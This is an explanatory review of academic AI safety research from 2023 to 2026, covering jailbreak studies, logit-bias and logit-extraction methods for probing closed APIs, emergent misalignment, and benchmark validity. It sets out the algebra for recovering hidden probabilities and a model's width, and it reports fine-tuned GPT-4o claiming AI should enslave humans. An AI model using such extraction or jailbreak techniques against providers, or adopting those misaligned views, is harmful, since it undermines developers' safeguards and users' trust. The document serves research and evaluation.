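The evidence on whether these papers repeat earlier work is mixed. Iyer and colleagues found that only about 18% of the attack mentions they extracted were presented as new, but a low share is natural because most papers mention older attacks for comparison. The share for methods of generating attacks was just 11%, which is stronger evidence of repetition, and they read this as a shift from discovery to refinement. They found 67 separately named attacks under GCG alone, 27 of them presented as new. They also found papers that had rediscovered an existing attack without crediting it. But the subject matter has broadened.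 Attacks that bypass a model's safety training fell from 92% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while attacks that hijack the tools a model controls grew from 5% to 16%.

The best argument for the papers is that developers seem to act on them. Rando and colleagues themselves describe companies patching their products as new attacks appear, training models on known attacks, and adding separate classifiers to catch harmful text. GPT-4o's resistance to GCG is consistent with this, but the evidence is circumstantial. Many jailbreaks first spread on social media and hobbyist websites, and Souly and colleagues included several of these in their tests. A developer that hardened a model may therefore have been responding to its own users. Seven companies also promised the White House in July 2023 that they would red-team their models, before most of the papers were published.

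Outsiders can rarely tell whether a paper led to a fix, because they would need access to the model from before and after the change, along with the developer's account of what it changed. A quick patch makes the paper more useful to the public but harder for other scientists to reproduce. Academics who attacked open-weight models could at least produce results that others could check.

How much the measurement problems matter depends on what a paper claims. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof". One reply that an expert confirms is dangerous shows that a safeguard can fail, whatever the success rate. Rando and colleagues likewise accept attacks on loosely defined problems where the potential harm is clear and immediate, but they want papers that aim at scientific understanding to work on smaller, precisely defined problems. By these standards,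 the early jailbreak papers were worth writing even where their percentages were wrong. A 2026 paper that presents another attack variant with a higher success rate is harder to justify, unless it shows that the attack works where asking repeatedly does not.

### How robust the models of 2025 and 2026 are

No single figure describes how well current models resist attack, for the reasons above. Current models are harder to jailbreak than their predecessors, at least with familiar methods. Srivastava and colleagues report that coaxing newer models into harmful output has become increasingly difficult, and Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in general.

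Srivastava and colleagues describe a study in which attackers who tailored their methods to each defense got past a broad set of recent defenses more than 90% of the time. Against fixed lists of attacks, the same defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The result covers only those defenses and doesn't give a failure rate for any company's current product. Newer models also have weaknesses that refusal tests don't cover. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that made nine frontier models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly, which would increase the user's or provider's bill.

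Rando and colleagues think developers may have made models safer in the average case while barely improving the worst case. A model that fails on one try in 1,000 will seem safe to almost every user, but someone who can automate 1,000 independent tries has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The more capable the model is, the more harm that one success could do.

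## 2023 to 2026: log-probabilities, logit bias and fine-tuning in place of weights

Some developers let their API customers read log-probabilities, add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, and fine-tune a private copy of the model on the developer's servers. These grey-box controls gave customers more access than reading a model's replies but less than holding its weights. Academics used them to study questions about closed models that they could answer only poorly, or not at all, from sampled text. By the end of 2026, OpenAI's most capable model no longer returned log-probabilities, and the company was closing its fine-tuning service.

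### What log-probabilities measure

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can measure confidence as the probability the model gives its top answer. When that probability is about 80%, a calibrated model is right about 80% of the time. A model that is right only 60% of the time is overconfident, and a program that uses its confidence to refer doubtful cases to a person would refer too few. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed good calibration on such questions before human-feedback training and clearly worse calibration afterwards. Outsiders could run the same check on a finished product when they had access to log-probabilities. Otherwise, they have to ask each question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence, which tests something different.

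Log-probabilities can also show that a model has memorized a test. The log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

log P(text) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

A model that never saw a benchmark's file in training should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to other orders. A researcher can test this by computing log P for the published order and for 99 random ones. If the model never saw the file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. The test misses a model that learned from paraphrased questions, and it can mislead if the published order follows some natural pattern. It also needs log-probabilities for text that the researcher supplies, whereas most APIs give them only for text that the model writes. *Stealing Part of a Production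 Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI once provided them for supplied text too but removed that option in 2023.

The third use is detecting small changes in a model's behavior. A single call can measure the chance of a rare opening such as "Sure", so a researcher can compare that chance before and after an update without sampling thousands of replies. In practice the comparison may take more than two calls, because identical requests to OpenAI's API could return slightly different probabilities. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, suggest that the cause was copies of the model running on different hardware.

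### How logit bias revealed hidden probabilities

APIs usually listed only the few most likely tokens, often five, out of a vocabulary of around 100,000. If "Sure" was not among the five, its probability was hidden. Many APIs also let users add a chosen number to a token's logit before the softmax. This setting, called logit bias, was meant for uses such as blocking unwanted words. Finlayson and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues (2023) with the idea of using it to recover the hidden probabilities.

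The method takes a few lines of algebra. Let z be the token's logit, and let S be the sum of exp(logit) over all the other tokens. At a temperature of 1, the token's probability is p = eᶻ / (eᶻ + S), so its odds are

p / (1 − p) = eᶻ / S

Adding a bias b changes z to z + b and leaves S alone. The odds therefore grow by a factor of eᵇ. If q is the probability that the API reports after the bias, then

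q / (1 − q) = eᵇ × p / (1 − p)

and solving for the original probability gives

p = q / (q + eᵇ(1 − q))

Suppose a logit bias of 5 raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.5. Since e⁵ is about 148.4, the original probability was 0.5 / (0.5 + 74.2), or about 0.0067. The researcher can calculate this without ever seeing the model choose the word.

The formula fails when the bias is very large. OpenAI allowed biases of up to 100, and e¹⁰⁰ has 44 digits, so q rounds to 1 and the information in 1 − q is lost. Finlayson and colleagues avoided this by comparing the biased token with the model's usual top choice, which they left unbiased. If a token is 8 times as likely as the top choice after a bias of 10, it was originally 8 / e¹⁰, or about 0.00036, times as likely. An API that lists five tokens gives four such comparisons per call, so recovering all 100,000 probabilities for one prompt takes about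 25,000 calls.

Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't fully prevent this. A researcher can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it, and the bias needed is the gap between that token's logit and the top one. The best version of this method that Carlini and colleagues tested took an average of 3.7 queries per logit.

### What the outputs revealed about the model's size

In March 2024, both teams showed that full sets of logits also reveal part of a model's design. Just before it computes the logits, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of d numbers, its hidden state. The length of this list, d, is the model's hidden width, and it is usually far smaller than the vocabulary. A fixed matrix W turns the hidden state x into the logits z:

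z = Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_d w_d

Here w₁ to w_d are the columns of W. Every set of logits the model can produce is a weighted sum of these d columns, so all its logits lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary.

In a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden width of 2, and an output matrix W with columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the third logit is always the sum of the first two. An outsider who doesn't know W but has seen the outputs (2, 1, 3) and (1, 4, 5) can work out that an output beginning 5, 2 must end in 7. This third output, like every later one, is a linear combination of the first two outputs.

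Researchers find the width of a real model by collecting full outputs for many prompts and counting how many are independent, meaning that no combination of the others reproduces them. The count stops rising at the width, d. Rounding errors make the exact count unreliable, so researchers look for a sharp drop in the outputs' singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because, for any one prompt, the two differ by the same constant for every token.

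Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models whose widths they already knew. For five of them, the result was within one of the true width. For the smallest GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of the official 768, but they found that the model uses only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then applied the method to the company's models and found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. They also recovered the matrix W of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix. Outsiders cannot determine that matrix this way, because any change to the hidden state leaves the outputs the same if a matching change to W cancels it.

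The two teams differed in how certain they were about GPT-3.5 Turbo and how much they published. Carlini, at Google DeepMind, had co-authors there and at ETH Zurich, two other universities and OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed that their figures for two versions of the model were exactly right but asked them not to publish them, and they agreed. Finlayson and colleagues, all at the University of Southern California, published their estimate. In nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of the model, they saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the estimate up. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought it likely that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about that many for each token. This last inference is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because the model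 could have unusual proportions, and some designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

Researchers can also use the output space to detect when a developer has changed a model. If the probabilities change but the space doesn't, the developer has probably edited a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the space itself changes, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. This would have helped with the unannounced updates that made jailbreak results so hard to reproduce. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated the principle on saved training checkpoints of a small open model and could tell each checkpoint from the ones before and after it, but they did not use it to detect a company's unannounced update.

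### How the companies responded

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Possible defenses included removing logit bias, adding noise to the outputs, and refusing any request that combined logit bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI's API now returns log-probabilities computed before the bias is applied, so the algebra above no longer works.

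The two teams disagreed about whether this was a flaw. Finlayson and colleagues thought developers should consider leaving the access in place, because outsiders could use it to check up on them and knowing a model's width would not help a competitor rebuild the model. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a security hole, although they too saw no immediate practical consequences from learning the last layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. Companies had more reason to worry about revealing full outputs than about revealing the width, because a rival can use full outputs to train a cheaper imitation. Finlayson and colleagues replied that this threat already existed and that their method only made it more efficient, though that may have been enough to worry a company with a product to protect.

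### What a fine-tuning API offers and hides

To fine-tune a closed model, a customer uploads a file of example conversations and chooses a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data. The developer trains a copy on its own machines and gives the customer a name for querying it. The customer never sees the weights or gradients, and may not know whether the developer adjusted all the weights or only added an adapter, a much smaller set of numbers that modifies them. Finlayson and colleagues thought that outsiders might detect an adapter from its limited effect on the output space, but left that to future work.

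Even so, researchers could now run controlled experiments on a frontier company's model by changing only one feature of the training examples and comparing the results. Academic teams found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training.

The best-known discovery from this kind of work is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues, from the nonprofit Truthful AI and several universities, reported it in 2025. They used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. On eight questions unrelated to programming, which they had selected for the main test, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave essentially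 none. The fine-tuned model's rate was considerably lower on a wider set of questions.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, the effect did not arise in the controls, where Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code or on insecure code in an educational setting. So neither fine-tuning in general nor the security holes alone caused it. It seems to have depended on the assistant harming a user who didn't know it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, so a peculiarity of OpenAI's hidden training process is unlikely to explain it.

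*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reproduced the effect in three families of open-weight models, the smallest with half a billion parameters, using other harmful data such as bad medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), from OpenAI, identified features inside GPT-4o linked to the behavior, including one associated with toxic characters. Adjusting these features could strengthen or suppress the misalignment. Outsiders had discovered the effect in GPT-4o through the API, but explaining it in that model required the weights, which only OpenAI and its hosts had.

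### Log-probabilities disappear from the newest models

The strongest models since late 2024 have mostly been reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many of them return no log-probabilities. A participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says the omission began with o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the API's response that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

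For a while there were exceptions. Users in that second thread found that GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 still returned the log-probability of the chosen token. Requests for two or more alternatives produced server errors on all but GPT-5.1. The requests they posted had reasoning switched off. The users couldn't tell whether OpenAI was withdrawing the feature or had broken it by accident, so it would be risky to base a research project on it.

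According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom temperature values. Losing the temperature setting matters too, because researchers have used high temperatures to bring out replies that a model rarely gives. Google made a similar change. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that log-probabilities worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models. Someone replied that this was intended and that no 3.X model returns them. Anthropic's API still did not offer log-probabilities in 2025.

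Log-probabilities would also be harder to interpret for a reasoning model. Once the model has written several pages of working, the probability of its final answer depends on those pages, and may be close to 100% even if another run would have reached a different conclusion. To measure the model's overall uncertainty, a researcher would have to sample many runs anyway. But the loss of log-probabilities does make it harder to detect small shifts and memorized text.

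### OpenAI closes fine-tuning

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning in three steps. Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to start that same day. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to create new jobs on July 2. Active customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. Posters in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* and *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that the company wanted to save money or computing power.

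On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on January 14, 2027, along with all their fine-tuned versions. A researcher who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have eight days to study the result. A user's list in *Deprecation notice* marks only those four models as open to fine-tuning. A commenter in the winding-down thread also named o4-mini, but its shutdown was scheduled even earlier.

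OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy commits it to at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. A user complained about this on OpenAI's forum in October. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist from early December, still listed January as the date.

Since May, therefore, only existing customers have been able to start repeating Betley and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o, and nobody will be able to query the resulting model after mid-January. Other companies have also sold fine-tuning access. In 2024 Anthropic opened fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, then its smallest current model, through Amazon's cloud, and Google let customers tune several Gemini models. But GPT-4o was unusual because it was its company's flagship when outsiders could first fine-tune it. Open-weight models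 are the lasting alternative for most academics.

### What retired snapshots do to replication

A model snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a hosted model. Snapshots partly solved the problem of silent updates, because researchers could name the exact version they tested and others could query the same one, but only while the developer kept it running.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed October 23 as the shutdown date for many of the model versions that academics had used in several years of work. They included GPT-4 from June 2023, GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, the last standard GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first GPT-4o, and the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. By November, these versions no longer appeared on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. Shutdown dates can be hard to establish. In August, the page listed one GPT-4 preview version both as shut down in March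 and as due to shut down in October.

The two hidden-width papers show how shutting down models prevents replication. OpenAI shut down ada and babbage, two of the five models in Carlini and colleagues' study, in January 2024, two months before the results appeared. It scheduled the other three for shutdown on September 28, 2026, and the model that Finlayson and colleagues measured for October 23. Now that OpenAI no longer sells that model, nobody can query it again to check Finlayson and colleagues' guess that its hidden width was 4,096, but OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the width.

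Saved outputs preserve some of the evidence. On September 10 and 11, 2024, Stanford (2024) stored its safety benchmark results for a GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot that OpenAI shut down on September 13. The files hold the request, reply and score for each item. Another researcher can rescore the replies with a better judge, which would fix one of the main faults of the early jailbreak papers. But the files don't show how the model would have answered the same request a second time, or a slightly different one. In October 2026, someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived outputs, logs and benchmark data from the same snapshot.

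OpenAI recommends a replacement for each retired model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol for the 2023 version of GPT-4. Researchers can't use the replacement to check whether a claim about GPT-4 was true, though it may be fine for a business whose software needs a capable model.

Researchers also have less time to replicate results. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was available for about 40 months, while the first version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. Preview models may shut down on two weeks' notice. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but a university group is unlikely to do that to check someone else's paper.

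### Which white-box questions these tools answered

Outsiders used these tools to answer very few questions strictly about a model's internals. They learned the hidden width of several models and, up to an unknown transformation, the last layer of two small, old ones. Anyone with the weights can read both directly. A safety researcher can't learn from either what a model represents or why it refuses a request.

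In the earlier sycophancy example, log-probabilities would show a two-point difference in how likely the model is to give a certain answer to conservative and liberal users, which a modest sample of conversations would miss. This makes the black-box test much better, but it still can't show whether the model represents the user's politics internally and would answer differently because of them in a conversation the auditor didn't think to try.

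Fine-tuning came closer to weight access than log-probabilities or logit bias did, because it let outsiders change the weights and observe the effects, though they couldn't see the change itself. Emergent misalignment is a finding about how a model generalizes from its training, and prompting the original GPT-4o would not have revealed it. Of the three tools, fine-tuning probably contributed most to safety research, so its withdrawal is the most serious loss. Companies can still run such experiments on their own models, but outsiders now need a company's permission to test whether its next flagship generalizes as badly.

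## 2022 to 2026: benchmarks and evaluations become university work

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Testing a closed model on one usually requires only a paid API account, so universities could keep doing this work as developers withdrew access to log-probabilities and fine-tuning. Other researchers can also reuse a benchmark for years, and a test written by a few doctoral students can become one on which every company reports results.

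### How researchers make a benchmark

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. The claim is whatever the researchers conclude about a model's reasoning from its score.

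Researchers then need items, the individual questions. They can write them, take them from human exams or older benchmarks, or have a language model generate them. They also need a baseline. Guessing on four-choice questions gives 25% on average, so a score of 30% is only slightly better than guessing. Many researchers also test people on the same items.

A model trained on a test's answers can recite them, so some researchers keep part of the test private. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrates the danger of fully public tests with "cheating" models trained on the test sets of ten public benchmarks. Private questions are less protected when the model is closed, because researchers have to send them to the developer's servers to run the test.

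Universities have experts in most of the subjects that a benchmark might cover, and testing a model takes far less computing than training one.

### HELM and BBQ

By 2022, developers were testing their models on such different tasks that outsiders could hardly compare the models. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* with HELM, a Stanford benchmark that covered 30 models from 12 organizations and had 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarizing news. Before HELM, published results for each model covered an average of 17.9% of these scenarios. The Stanford team raised this to 96.0% and gave every model the same kind of prompt.

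Where possible, the researchers scored each scenario on calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy. On one reading test, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia ranked third with 72.6% accuracy, but fell to 38.9% when the researchers made changes such as adding typing errors.

The evaluation cost $38,001 in API fees and used about 19,500 GPU hours. That GPU time was roughly an eighth of what OpenAI spent training its *Minecraft* agent, but still more than most university groups could afford. The evaluation also depended partly on the companies for access, since several of the models were closed to the public. It did not include Google's PaLM, which Liang and colleagues expected to do well.

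The team published its prompts and the models' answers, so others could build on the work without paying for it again. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), for example, used HELM's scores for 37 models to study how to test models with less computation.

HELM's safety tests included BBQ, which researchers at New York University had built to measure social bias. In a typical item, the model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then answers a question about which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype. Other items include the missing fact to test whether the model can use it.

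BBQ gives an accuracy score and a separate bias score, and companies usually report the accuracy. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial model releases. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores had bunched near the top. BBQ was not among them, so its scores still differ between models, though the differences may not reflect how biased the models are.

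### SWE-bench, from 1.96% to retirement

*SWE-bench* tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it at Princeton and the University of Chicago from existing code changes instead of writing new questions. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 open-source Python projects and selected the accepted ones that resolved a reported problem and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass.

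SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks. In each, the model receives a problem report and a codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce a fix that passes hidden tests. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In one experiment, the team ran GPT-4 on only a random quarter of them because the full set cost too much.

SWE-bench measures capability, and a model that programs better isn't necessarily safer or more dangerous. But companies use capability tests to decide when they need safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench and several other tests to track whether models could act autonomously. If such a test underestimates a model's capabilities, the company may add safeguards too late.

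OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that SWE-bench underestimated models. One task asked for a fix to a setting that the program ignored, but the hidden test also required a warning message whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the problem report. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task, and removed any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks reviewed. With the original SWE-bench team, OpenAI then released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new version, up from 16% on the original. Some of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

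SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model announcements. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these had serious faults, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gave 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, which the leading models had nearly reached.

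Some models also solved tasks they shouldn't have been able to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its private reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce parts of some original problem reports or fixes from memory. Outsiders could repeat much of this questioning through APIs, but they couldn't read GPT-5.2's full reasoning.

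In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The Decoder pointed out that the company might have had a strategic reason, since contamination can make rivals look better. But OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model and published examples that others could check.

It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark that includes private code, from the company Scale. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI judged about 30% of those tasks to be broken.

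Even a well-built test can miss faults that a programmer would notice. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review fixes by AI models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that they reviewed 296 AI fixes, along with human fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human fixes. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. The models had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer would, so the result doesn't show the limit of what they can do.

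Jimenez and colleagues could afford to make SWE-bench because they took its questions and tests from existing projects. That also brought in the unfair tests and meant the answers could appear in models' training data. Better benchmarks need more human work. The newer *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) used 100 tasks written by practicing engineers and withheld 76 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, too close to say which was better. If having engineers write the tasks becomes normal for coding benchmarks, universities will find it harder to compete with companies that can pay for hundreds of hours of engineers' time.

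Careful record-keeping requires fewer resources. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes publishing rankings only with audit results, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any corrected set of tasks.

### How far safety scores follow capability

A company can train a larger model, score higher on a safety benchmark, and present this as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how easily this could happen. The team came from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and several universities, including Berkeley and Stanford.

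They began with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary capability benchmarks. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weighted combination of these scores that varies most between models. That one combination accounted for 70.8% of all the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then compared the models' order by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

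ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Identical orders give 100%, and opposite orders give −100%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
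| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, with the missing fact supplied | Using the information given | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not relying on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| GCG | Resisting an automated jailbreak | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

A higher score means a safer model in every row. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. With only 26 models, the weaker correlations, such as the one for GCG, are hard to distinguish from zero.

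The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. If one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But for right-or-wrong outcomes their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because the score improves with accuracy as well as calibration. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and good Brier scores, but only a 20.1% correlation for a metric that isolates calibration error.

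A benchmark can correlate highly with capabilities and still be valid. TruthfulQA could measure truthfulness well if more capable models are more truthful. But safety researchers might then do more good by working on problems that scaling alone won't solve. WMDP measures one such problem, knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and computer attacks. More capable models have more of this knowledge, so they get worse safety scores.

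Ren and colleagues also criticize Google DeepMind for presenting as evidence of safety its results on the version of BBQ that supplies the missing fact. BBQ's designers had included that version only for comparison.

### What benchmarks with the same label measure

Desai and colleagues at Michigan, Stanford, Microsoft and elsewhere tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks generally did, but safety benchmarks often didn't, and some pairs of refusal or bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A benchmark's scoring method predicted how closely it agreed with others better than its subject did. A company that reports one "bias" score may therefore look good or bad depending on which benchmark it picked.

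BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A model might answer "John" to the gym question because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. Bias and refusal may each cover several different behaviors, in which case the scores shouldn't be expected to agree. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

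Bean and colleagues, led from Oxford, looked for the causes of such problems in benchmark design. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as is typical for a concept like "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgment, and when two people coded the same article they agreed only moderately well.

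Just 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which is an easy fault to fix. For a model that scores p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Comparing two models task by task can detect smaller differences, but a lead of one point usually means little.

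### Who tests models before release

Universities build many of the tests, but developers mostly ask other organizations to examine a model before release, probably for largely practical reasons. METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute have all done this work, although government testers lost some of their access in 2026.

A developer may allow only a few weeks for testing before a model's release, and then change the date. METR and Apollo have full-time staff who can start testing when the model is ready. University groups rely heavily on doctoral students, who have courses and theses to finish and leave after a few years. The model might also be released before a university's lawyers approve an agreement.

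Security is another obstacle. A developer that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off will want few people to have access, on closely controlled machines, but most university departments have open networks and many visitors. Government institutes can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which helps testers judge whether a model's advice would work.

Confidentiality is probably the hardest problem for a university to solve. Testers often have to accept limits on what they publish, and a doctoral student who can't publish may have nothing to put in a thesis. Many American universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication, partly because research they can publish freely is exempt from most export controls. A permanent, well-funded university center could hire staff and secure its computers, but it would still face the conflict between confidentiality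 and publication.

Universities still supply much of what these testers use. METR drew on SWE-bench for its study of maintainers, and a researcher from the AI Security Institute worked on the Oxford-led review. Published jailbreaks give testers a starting point for their own attacks. Universities also train many of the people these organizations hire.

They also publish data that could make testing faster. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* offers the results of 134 systems on each of the 500 tasks, 67,000 in all. The lab fits them with the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for reading and ability tests:

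p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here p is the chance that a system solves a task, θ is the system's ability, and z is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%. A tester who already knows the difficulties can skip tasks that a new model will almost certainly pass or fail, which helps when there are only a few weeks for testing. The estimates can mislead if the model has memorized some of the answers.

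Public benchmarks may matter most where the government has no strong testing body. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting up institutions. Researchers in those countries can run a published benchmark on any model they can access through an API, but usually only after the model is released.

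## 2023 to 2026: open-weight models and theory

Benchmarks measure a model's behavior, but to explain that behavior researchers usually have to examine the model's internals, which the companies with the strongest models keep private. University groups still didn't need a company's permission to examine models whose weights anyone could download, or to prove theorems about AI systems, which doesn't require running a model.

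### Reading and changing activations

Recording activations shows what information a model holds but not whether the model uses it, so researchers also change activations partway through a run and check whether the output changes.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), a team led from Northeastern University, show how to change a model's activations with a few lines of code. They gave the prompt "The truth is the" to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. At the last word of the prompt, they set the activations of three neurons in a middle layer to 10, then let the computation continue. This inverted the meaning of the output, so that the model wrote "lie", for example, instead of "truth".

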